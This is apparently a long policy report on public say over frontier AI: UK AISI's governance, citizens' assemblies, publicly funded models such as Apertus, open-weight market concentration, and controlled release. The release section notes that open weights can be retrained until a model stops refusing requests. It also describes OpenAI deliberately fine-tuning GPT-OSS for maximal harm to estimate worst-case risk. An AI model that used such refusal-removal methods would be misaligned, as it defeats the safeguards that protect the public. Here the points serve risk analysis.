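Public funding does not guarantee the public a say over frontier AI. A budget vote decides how much money an agency gets, but the agency may still publish nothing, consult nobody and have no members of the public on its board. American taxpayers paid for the El Capitan supercomputer, which mainly does nuclear weapons research, and CAISSI kept its budget after officials told it to stop publishing assessments. A legislature can threaten to withhold the next year's funding, but cutting a small testing agency's budget would mostly help the companies it tests.

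### Who directs UK AISI?

Ministers set the institute's priorities. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He said in a written statement to Parliament that the institute had always focused on serious security risks and that other programmes dealt with bias and discrimination. Someone more worried about biased hiring software than biological weapons could lobby ministers or wait for an election, but had no formal way to influence what the institute studied.

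The AI Security Institute's leaders come from technology, security and government. The institute describes its chair, Ian Hogarth, as a leading technology investor and its advisory board as leaders in national security and machine learning. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and advised the prime minister on AI before taking the role. The Cabinet Office announced her appointment in September in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These people have relevant expertise, but the institute's description of itself doesn't mention seats for members of the public or public consultation.

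Another British panel shows that wider membership is possible. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes a pilot group that advises the government on using AI in public services. The government wanted it to include frontline workers and civil society groups as well as academics and companies. Arnstein would probably have called this placation, since ministers can ignore the panel's advice. Even so, a similar panel at UK AISI would bring in people who had never worked for an AI company or a security agency.

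Board appointments can also create conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, who chairs the research funder ARIA, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep both positions. The chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister that this was a clear conflict of interest (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked how the government had assessed it and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and she planned to publish the reply. Publicity can embarrass a minister into acting, but the committee cannot remove ARIA's chair.

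### What can Parliament compel?

Parliament can usually get a response from the government about UK AISI, though not always a useful one. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. In *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), the minister replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, but did not answer yes or no. Committee reports get more attention. For example, the government has two months to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), but it may reject every recommendation.

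A reorganisation has made scrutiny of UK AISI more complicated. The prime minister moved the institute from the technology department to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*), but the committee that has pressed it hardest is responsible for a different department (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The committee still questioned the institute on 13 October, after waiting since July for a meeting. MPs also heard that day from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and from former employees who had left over safety concerns (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). They could therefore compare the companies' accounts with those of former employees.

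Some important information reaches the public only because a politician chooses to share it. In November 2026, UK AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A prime minister who disliked the warning could have kept it private. A duty to publish such advice, with dangerous details removed, would prevent this.

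### Who directs public compute?

In the United States, NSF and its partner agencies set NAIRR's priorities, and companies that donate machines help allocate them. Outsiders could comment on the plans, but the pilot relied heavily on company resources despite the AI Now Institute's objections. NAIRR is more open about its results than UK AISI because it publishes information about every award. Congress can influence NAIRR through NSF's budget but has not yet passed a law establishing it.

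*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares such programmes with shared resources that communities manage for themselves. It draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, which found that the arrangements that lasted tended to follow eight principles. One is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.

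NAIRR fails that test because officials decide who is eligible and how to allocate computing time. EuroHPC meets another of Ostrom's principles because national computing centres work within a larger European body, but its users are also far from governing it themselves. Garrido-Merchán bases his account of NAIRR on the plan its task force published in 2023. The pilot's rules support the same conclusion, because researchers can propose their own projects but cannot vote on how the programme chooses among them.

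Letting users govern these bodies would not necessarily give the wider public a say. If the researchers who use NAIRR elected its board, they might vote for more computing time and fewer reporting duties. A taxpayer who wanted the machines to go to cancer research, or who opposed making AI more capable, would have no vote. Garrido-Merchán also points out that sharing compute does not share power if the resulting model's weights stay private. The public would therefore need a say over what happens to the models as well as who gets the machines.

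### Experiments in public input

Companies and public bodies have tried several ways of asking people about AI. The company figures below come from *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay by Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's programme and campaigns for citizens' assemblies. The other figures come from ai@cam's *AI Public Dialogues*, Waind, Porter and Kashef's *Let’s talk AI*, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* and The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

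| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | about 1,000 Americans | principles for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a test model on them |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, OpenAI, 2023 | 10 teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | ways to collect public input | the teams built prototypes |
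| Community Forums, Meta, 2023 and 2024 | more than 1,000 people each time | chatbots' transparency, cultural sensitivity and data retention | no standing forum followed |
| ai@cam dialogues, Cambridge and Liverpool, 2024 | 40 members of the public | AI in public services | a record of public views |
| DARE UK pilot, 2025 | 22 people in England | AI and sensitive research data | lessons for a larger dialogue |
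| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, 2026 | 99 people at a one-day stakeholder assembly | skills, infrastructure, health data and oversight | recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments |
| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | about 150 randomly selected EU citizens | democratic resilience, including AI | 23 recommendations to the European Commission |

Collective Constitutional AI is the clearest case of public input changing a model. The Collective Intelligence Project calls such exercises alignment assemblies, because they try to align AI with what a group of people wants. Participants helped write principles, and Anthropic trained a model to follow them. In some areas the model was less biased than one trained on principles from Anthropic's staff. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that a small internal team had written, with input from outside experts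 and Claude itself. In 2025 the company had also used an AI interviewer to ask almost 81,000 users in 159 countries how they used Claude and what they hoped for from it, but those users had no control over the constitution either.

OpenAI's programme shows how much the results depend on the questions and the participants. One of its teams worked with vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project for online public debate. According to the team's report, *Recursive Public*, at least 70% of participants agreed on 307 of 389 statements in a global exercise to set priorities. In a separate exercise on regional and cultural differences, a group of young people reached that level of agreement on only two of 51 statements. These results suggest that broad agreement on priorities may disappear once people discuss whose values a model should follow, though the groups and questions were too different for a direct comparison.

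The public exercises in the table had little to do with frontier models. Participants in the DARE UK pilot kept returning to ChatGPT when the organisers wanted to discuss sensitive research data, according to DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use* (2026). The organisers blamed media coverage and plan to keep future discussions more focused. But people may also have wanted to talk about the AI systems they knew, which a separate dialogue on frontier models would let them do.

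None of the sponsors appears to have promised in advance to adopt the results or to justify rejecting them. The European Commission says its panel's proposals will "inform" its work. The British government funded a dialogue on AI skills, but *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) states that its findings do not represent government policy. This disclaimer is normal for commissioned research, but it leaves participants with no way to tell whether their advice mattered. A sponsor could easily fix this by publishing a response to each recommendation that says when it will act or why it won't.

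### Can the public govern technical and secret work?

There are good reasons not to put a safety test to a public vote. Few people could judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability is well designed, and publishing the details of some tests would help attackers. Some decisions also have to be made quickly. UK AISI stopped the Mythos 5 runs within an hour of a security alert, while a citizens' assembly usually needs several weekends.

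In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) accepts this objection for some tasks but not others. An assembly is badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, but it can decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept, since specialists have no special authority on those questions. It can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether they stayed within them.

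Scientists can measure how much a model helps people without a scientific background plan the recovery of a virus, as in UK AISI's virus study, but they cannot tell from the result whether the risk is acceptable and the company should release the model. The Society for Computers & Law reports that MPs found companies were using different safety thresholds and deciding for themselves whether their models met them.

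An assembly choosing a threshold would still need expert help. The study found a 4.7-fold rise in odds, which could mean that the share of people with a workable plan rose from 20% to about 54%, or only from 1% to about 4.5%. Participants would need to know which was closer to the truth, and how many people with a workable plan could carry it out.

Whoever explains the options to participants can steer the result. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds because they thought a modest request was more likely to succeed. Nobody had told them that free health insurance might be possible. An assembly on AI could make the same mistake if UK AISI offered it three thresholds for releasing a model and never mentioned that the assembly could recommend a ban. Letting participants call their own witnesses, including critics of the institute, would reduce this risk.

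Many people may prefer experts to have a large role. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards. The public could still choose the aims and leave the testing to experts.

Elected representatives could examine secret evidence more easily than a randomly chosen assembly could. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, already questions the spy agencies in private and publishes what it safely can. A similar committee could see UK AISI's confidential results and tell the public whether ministers had acted on them. This accountability would be indirect, since voters would have to trust the committee.

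Even if citizens ran UK AISI completely, a company could ignore its findings and sell the model anyway. To control frontier AI, the public needs either a body with power over companies, such as the regulator that MPs have proposed, or something that companies need from the public. Chan and colleagues suggest training data, and propose a national trust that would collect it from the internet, license it to commercial developers and demand a share of their revenue. Its trustees would represent a range of views in society and report regularly to the legislature. However, the trust would have little bargaining power if developers could collect the same data themselves or train on text written by other models.

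### Whose public counts?

Frontier models affect people everywhere, but most of the companies that build them are governed by US or Chinese law. British voters can remove the ministers responsible for UK AISI, but not the American officials who reportedly asked companies to keep new models from it. After Britain regained access, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that no arrangement is certain to last when a country relies on someone else's technology, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Most countries have neither a well-funded institute like Britain's nor enough influence in Washington to complain.

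A global citizens' assembly would give these countries a voice, but the governments with the most power over AI would have the least reason to obey it. If 1,000 seats were allocated in proportion to population, the United States would have about 40, Britain eight and India almost 180. This would be fair to people as individuals, but the American government would be asked to follow an assembly in which 96% of the members came from other countries.

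Campaigners hope to influence governments without binding them. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Tim Davies and co-authors, proposes community assemblies around the world and "docking points" in international institutions, where officials would have to hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. The plan appeared on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). In September the Citizens' Track on AI campaign was still designing a toolkit for the local assemblies.

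DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide, so organisers have plenty of experience to draw on. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a global assembly that was already being set up, though its first subject was climate change.

Landemore thinks these methods may be too slow for AI. She suggests starting with a consultation inside popular chatbots, which could reach hundreds of millions of people within months, and then correcting its results through online discussions and national assemblies. The first stage would give AI companies a lot of influence over the public's answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 frontier models, which often expressed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries.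 A model that summarised millions of opinions might shift them towards the values it expresses. An independent team could check for this by having people summarise a random sample of the same answers and comparing their summaries with the model's.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, give a global assembly a more specific job. They compare an AI slowdown to a stag hunt that succeeds only if all the hunters cooperate. Each hunter may settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave. Similarly, a government might slow down if it trusted its rivals to do so. Evaluators would check whether companies were keeping to the agreed pace, and an assembly independent of companies and governments could be a witness that all sides trusted. But the assembly would know only what the evaluators could see, so a government that suspected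 a rival of hiding a training run would want access to data centres before it trusted anyone's assurance.

Countries without frontier developers can also act through their own governments. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek agreement that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. Voters in G20 countries could then judge their leaders on the result. Most countries have no seat of their own in the G20, so their citizens would depend on what other governments negotiated.

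## Does public access to foundation models reduce concentration?

People who have no say over how a company runs its model can escape the company's control if they can switch to another model. Open-weight models have made switching cheaper and easier, but publicly funded models have contributed little to that so far. The most popular open-weight models now come from a few Chinese companies, so some users are becoming less dependent on American AI companies but more dependent on Chinese ones.

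### What the provider can take back

| Form of access | What users can do | What the provider can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | send requests and build products on the answers | the model itself, its price and its terms of use |
| Open weights | run, adapt and study the model on any suitable machine | future versions, but not the copies people already have |
| Fully open model (weights, data and code) | all of the above, plus check the training data and repeat or change the training | future versions, though others can carry on the work |
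| Publicly run hosting service | use a model without owning a machine, on terms a public body sets | the service, through a budget cut or a change of policy |

Governments can also interrupt hosted access. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June 2026 because of US export controls. A company whose product relied on the blocked model would have had to find a replacement at short notice.

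Nobody can recall open weights in this way. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) counts this as a danger, because developers cannot undo a release that criminals are misusing, but it also protects honest users from a change of policy. Developers can still attach stricter conditions to their next model. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models that require people to accept conditions or share information first rose from almost zero in 2022 to 3.6% in 2025.

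Weights are only useful to someone with a machine that can run them. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and would take up about 336 gigabytes, so running it requires several data-centre chips.

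Most people who want to use a large open model therefore still rent access from a hosting company. But any other company can host the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices can move to another and keep the model.

### Models built with public money

Switzerland has one of the most ambitious public models, Apertus. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The team trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 chips (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). About 40% of the data was not in English. The team left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their text, even if older copies were available.

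A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the larger model, that gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ in the earlier example of a training run. On the same assumptions about chips and prices as in that example, the run would take 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million. This excludes salaries, experiments and failed runs, so the whole project cost more.

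Apertus is well behind the frontier. Its developers compared it mainly with open models of similar size, and found it strongest on multilingual tests. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that some early users called it unusable. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can interpret images, but still has weaknesses on important tasks. The team is training version 2.0 for release in 2027, with a focus on programming, mathematics and AI agents. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, says the aim was never to rival ChatGPT, but to provide a foundation for others to adapt.

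Other public programmes have taken different routes:

- The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, makes the fully open OLMo models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters in late 2025. That year NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for science. Nvidia promised slightly more than half, so the dominant chipmaker is also a main sponsor of America's best-known fully open models.
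- OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, began work in 2025 on models for all the EU's official languages. Its budget was €37.4 million, of which the EU provided €20.6 million. By Josh You's estimate, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than half a day.
- Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts existing models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages. The government put S$70 million into the wider programme in 2023. Adapting a model costs much less than training one, but SEA-LION depends on other developers to keep releasing good models.

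### How much use do public models get?

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 organisations using it and more than 100 adapted versions. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 14.8 million downloads for Ai2 between August 2025 and March 2026. By then Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, had 942 million. In February 2026 people and programs downloaded Qwen models about 5.5 million times a day, more than they downloaded Apertus in its first year.

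These counts are a rough measure of use, because automated software may download the same small model thousands of times, and a large company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. But the gap is too wide for such errors to explain, so Apertus and OLMo are not yet rivals to the dominant developers.

Apertus is still useful to some public bodies. The Swiss canton of Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles sensitive papers in several languages, and for this kind of work, control over the data can matter more than a high score in mathematics. Artificialy, a local AI company, told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus for translating between Switzerland's national languages.

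Low use also makes a model harder to improve, because its developers see few real conversations. Since September 2026, the Swiss company Proton has offered Apertus in its AI assistant, where users can choose to share anonymised chats with the research team. This gives the team some of the feedback that commercial developers get.

### Public hosting

Citizens who cannot run a model themselves need someone to host it. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, suggest that a public body could do this by offering a basic service alongside commercial ones, setting up a national AI agency, or supporting library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models. They mention early efforts in Britain and Sweden to organise national systems similar to ChatGPT.

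Switzerland has so far relied mostly on companies to host its public model, Apertus. More than ten providers offer it, including Swisscom and Infomaniak. This gives users a choice of host and spares the universities the cost of running a round-the-clock service. However, none of these companies has to keep offering Apertus if customers lose interest. A public host with a duty to serve could keep the model available.

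A public host could run whichever open-weight model suited its users best and replace it when a better one appeared, instead of training its own. This would avoid the cost of keeping up with the frontier. The service would still have to be good enough for people to choose it. Vincent and colleagues consider irrelevance perhaps the biggest risk, although even an unpopular service would give the government expertise.

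Public hosts could also set a standard for reliability. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on competing hosts in three rounds and found that the same model could vary sharply in quality, speed and availability. One host's version performed nearly normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on problems requiring several steps of reasoning. Higher prices reliably bought more speed but not better answers. Small customers can't easily run such tests, so a public host that published its own results would give them a basis for comparison.

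### Prices and competition

Most evidence on this market comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's public data with records from Microsoft's cloud. During 2025, the number of companies hosting models rose from 27 to 90, and more than 20 of them sometimes offered the same model. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens.

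Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated what customers could save by switching from closed to open models. They used data from OpenRouter for May to September 2025. The site handled about 1% of global spending on running models in that period, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models dominated use and revenue, although they scored only about 10% higher on standard tests and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

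Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which customers had used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and did better on the tests. Moving those customers to the better open model would have cut average prices by over 70%. They estimated the whole market at $35.1 billion for 2025, and the same cut across it would have saved $24.8 billion. Using other estimates of the market's size, the savings ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

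These savings are probably too high, because test scores don't measure much of what customers pay for. A bank may value a contract with a familiar supplier, and a programmer may have spent months learning how one model behaves. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and treat the sum as a measure of how much such factors matter. The sum also shows how strong a hold closed providers have on their customers, since open models that match their test scores at a sixth of the price have not won most of the market. Demirer and colleagues found a similar attachment in the Microsoft data, where most firms that used several models still gave one of them over 90% of their work.

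Open models' share has grown since then. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, put it at about a third in late 2025 and suggested it had settled near 30%. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 60% of token requests from American users of OpenRouter went to open-weight models. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one covers only the United States. OpenRouter's data also may not represent the whole market, since its users can switch models unusually easily and many big customers buy directly from developers. The data also leave out companies that run open models on their own machines, and including them would raise the open share.

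Open models may also lower prices for people who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains this through the idea of an outside option, an alternative good enough to make a threat to leave believable. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. A customer who mentioned this to a closed provider might get a discount without switching. Market shares would then stay the same, so the HHI would not reflect the provider's loss of power over prices.

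The effect is weaker at the top of the market. Du found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models, while flagship prices did not fall steadily. A theoretical model in the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* may explain this. In it, customers with simple needs switch to the open AI model, those with demanding work stay with the closed one, and the closed provider cuts prices mainly for those in between.

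None of these studies can show what prices would have been without open models. Du finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, the month DeepSeek released a very cheap open model, but better chips and software were lowering costs too. The case for some effect is still strong, because dozens of companies competing to host the same model cannot charge much more than it costs them to run. There is much less evidence that publicly funded models have affected prices.

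### Does openness leave the same firms in charge?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that open models do little to disperse power when a few firms own the resources needed to build the next ones. Users can adapt the models, but the firms with the most compute and data decide what to train. Many users also rent machines from these firms to run the models, and find them through services the firms control. A company can profit from giving a model away if this brings customers to its cloud or spreads software that works best on its chips.

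*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines whether running models at home avoids concentration. It studies llama.cpp, free software for running open models on personal computers, through the 7,681 changes its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes at first but only about 30% by 2026, as company employees and the project's core team took over much of the work. About 800 changes supported Nvidia's chips, nearly twice as many as supported Apple's. In February 2026, llama.cpp's founders joined Hugging Face, which now both hosts most open models and employs the maintainers of one of the main tools for running them.

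But the same study contains some evidence against the critics. Llama.cpp supports chips from Apple, Intel, AMD and Huawei, which have little or no share of the cloud market for AI chips. The version for Nvidia chips made up 24.3% of the downloads that Lee and colleagues classified by type of chip, far below Nvidia's share of data-centre accelerators. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, but these figures suggest that people who run models at home depend on a wider range of chipmakers than data centres do. Because the software is free to copy, its users could also continue without Hugging Face if they found people to maintain it.

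Defenders of openness can also point out that the critics set a high standard. A hospital that can choose among 20 hosts has more bargaining power than one with a single supplier, even if neither could train a model. Researchers can examine the internals of an open-weight model without asking permission. Defenders can also cite publicly funded training, since the Swiss team used a public supercomputer and published its data and methods. The team still depended on a dominant firm, however, because its training software builds on Nvidia's.

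The critics are largely right about compute. Three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and few people who can run such a model could train a competitive one. The critics are less convincing about the market for running finished models, which new companies have entered rapidly. Openness has weakened companies' control over models they have already released, but has had much less effect on who can make the next generation.

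The market for open models is also concentrated. Aubakirova and colleagues list the ten developers whose open models handled the most tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025. DeepSeek had about 43% of the ten's tokens and Qwen 17%. The ten shares give an HHI of roughly 2,370, above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. DeepSeek's lead shrank during the year, and by the end no single model had more than a quarter of open-model use. This turnover shows that new developers can win customers quickly, but those that did in 2025 were mostly established companies or well-funded start-ups.

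### From American to Chinese suppliers

Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 leading open language models and grouped their developers by region.

| Total downloads by | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 177 million | 97 million | 65 million |
| March 2026 | 723 million | 1,150 million | 163 million |

The market became more concentrated as China overtook the United States. With each region counted as a single supplier, the HHI rose from about 3,910 in 2025 to 4,520 in 2026. Longpre and colleagues put China's share of recent downloads at only 17.1%, partly because they count all kinds of models, including thousands that individuals have adapted. But many of those adapted models are based on Chinese ones. By February 2026, Qwen was the basis for 69% of new adaptations of the models that Lambert and Brand tracked.

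*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how this lead can sustain itself. Wide use of a free model produces more adaptations and ideas for improvement, which make the model better and attract more users. China's government may also be helping. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they argued that China uses government support and low prices to make other countries dependent on its technology. If they are right, Chinese public money may have lowered AI prices in America more than America's own public models have.

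The chairmen examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Anysphere disclosed this only after releasing the model. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and that the companies also wanted speed and the freedom to adapt a model to their own data.

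Open weights can disperse power and then allow some of it to concentrate again. Free access to Kimi's weights let Anysphere, a smaller company, build a model to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Anysphere kept its own model's weights private. Cursor's users therefore gained another supplier, but they can't run or modify the model themselves, as Anysphere could with Kimi.

Dependence on open weights differs from dependence on a hosted service. Moonshot cannot switch off the copy of Kimi that Anysphere already has, and a company that runs a model on its own machines need not send data to China. But it has no guarantee of getting the next version. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, American companies could keep using their current models but would fall behind as others improved. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, adds that widely used models can spread political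 bias and security flaws even if Chinese officials do nothing to exploit them.

It is unclear how serious the security risk is. The House report warned that ordinary tests might miss hidden dangers. Uren finds this warning vague because it could apply to any AI system, and notes that DoorDash already treats all output from its models as untrusted. The economic risk is the stronger worry. If cheap Chinese models drove American developers out of business, buyers would have fewer alternatives when prices rose or releases stopped.

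The report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A ban alone could make the American market more concentrated by sending customers back to a few closed providers. The chairmen seem aware of this. In a July letter quoted by the House Homeland Security Committee, they accepted that Chinese models offer companies an alternative to a few proprietary providers, and called for stronger American open-weight models.

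Whether American open models would reduce concentration depends largely on who builds them. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron have been adopted especially widely for their size, according to Lambert and Brand. Replacing Chinese models with these would bring the supply back to America but leave it with two of the industry's most powerful companies. Public funding for developers such as Ai2 would spread the supply more widely, if their models became good enough for businesses to choose.

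### Which kind of democratisation does each form serve?

Seger and colleagues' four meanings of democratisation give different answers for each form of access.

| Form of access | Use | Development | Profits | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | strong, while the terms allow it | weak: users build products but cannot change the model freely | weak: the provider sets the price | none |
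| Open weights | strong for small models; large ones need a host | moderate: anyone can adapt the model, but few can train the next one | moderate: hosts and product makers share the income | weak: users control only their own copies |
| Fully open model | as for open weights | strongest, for those with enough compute | as for open weights | weak: outsiders can check decisions but not make them |
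| Publicly run hosting service | potentially strong, if the service is good | depends on the model it hosts | potentially moderate: the public can keep any surplus | potentially strong, if citizens or their representatives set the terms |

Hosted access does the most to widen use of AI, because anyone with a phone can try a frontier model. Open weights also widen use by pushing down prices. They let more people take part in development, though mainly in the later stages, and they help spread profits, because other companies can earn money from a model that its developer gives away. But they do not guarantee the public a share of those profits. No government, for example, has a claim on what Anysphere earns from Kimi.

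Outsiders can learn the most about a model when it is fully open. The Swiss AI Initiative publishes Apertus's data, code and the principles that guide its behaviour, so a Swiss citizen who objects to one of those principles can read it and train a version without it. But publication does not give that citizen a vote on the official version. Only a publicly run service offers an obvious way to provide one, since a council or parliament could decide which model to host, who may use it and what happens to users' data.

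## How is broad access balanced against controlled release?

Controlled release can keep a dangerous AI model away from criminals for a time, but it lets a company or a government decide who gets the benefits. Releasing the weights openly takes that decision away from both and lets outsiders examine the model, but nobody can recall the weights if criminals find a harmful use for them. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government tried several forms of controlled release on the Claude Mythos family of models. Many more people can apply to use Mythos now than in April, but Anthropic still chooses who gets access, with the US government's help for the most sensitive work.

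### Between closed and open

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of release rather than a choice between open and closed. A developer can keep a model to itself, release it in stages, let people use it through a website, let programmers connect their own software to it, publish the weights, or publish the data and code as well. At each successive level, more people can study and adapt the model, and the developer has less control. Publishing the weights is the sharpest change, and it cannot be undone.

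In 2025 Solaiman and several co-authors revised this view in *Beyond Release*, arguing that who can use a model depends not only on the release decision but also on the resources needed to run it, the technical skill it requires and how well it suits people's needs. These obstacles slow down criminals as well as honest users, though both can rent computers to run the model.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane argues for keeping model weights private. The developer runs the model on its own machines and lets people use it without giving them a copy. The developer has to limit what people use the model for and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or copying it. It can't prevent such workarounds if the weights are open, because a user can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests.

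Developers have since made the limits depend on who is asking. If an unverified user asks Claude to break into a network, a filter blocks the request, but a verified security tester may get help. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Anthropic's filters blocked in the morning and the company approved that afternoon. In April 2026, OpenAI similarly restricted a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.4 to verified defenders.

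### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposes judging an open model by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what existing tools allow, because a dangerous ability matters less if people can already get the same help elsewhere. In the paper's six-step test, an assessor names a specific threat, estimates the risk that exists without the open model, and considers the defences already in place. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

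Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had not gathered enough evidence to complete these steps. In one of their own examples, they judged that the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws was low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools. That judgement no longer holds for the strongest models, since Mythos can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

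OpenAI made the test stricter in 2025, before releasing its open-weight GPT-OSS models. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers trained a model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, because a criminal with the weights could do the same. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added little to what other open models could do.

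A remaining weakness is that the standard of comparison rises with each release. If ten releases in a row each make attackers 10% more capable than the one before, each looks almost harmless beside the last, but together they make attackers 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as capable. Assessors could catch this cumulative increase by also comparing every release with the tools that existed on a fixed date.

A government may decide not to use marginal risk at all. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts marginal risk with a capability-based approach, in which a sensitive ability justifies restrictions even if other models have it. Supporters can point out that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But almost every frontier model can do something that officials could call sensitive, which would let them restrict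 almost any model they chose.

Hoefer also thinks governments may drift towards the capability-based approach because it is more practical. To measure marginal risk, officials need to know what models all over the world can already do, but they can look for a sensitive ability by testing one model. The US government had the staff to run such tests by June 2026, but had not published which results would lead to which restrictions.

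### Mythos and Fable in 2026

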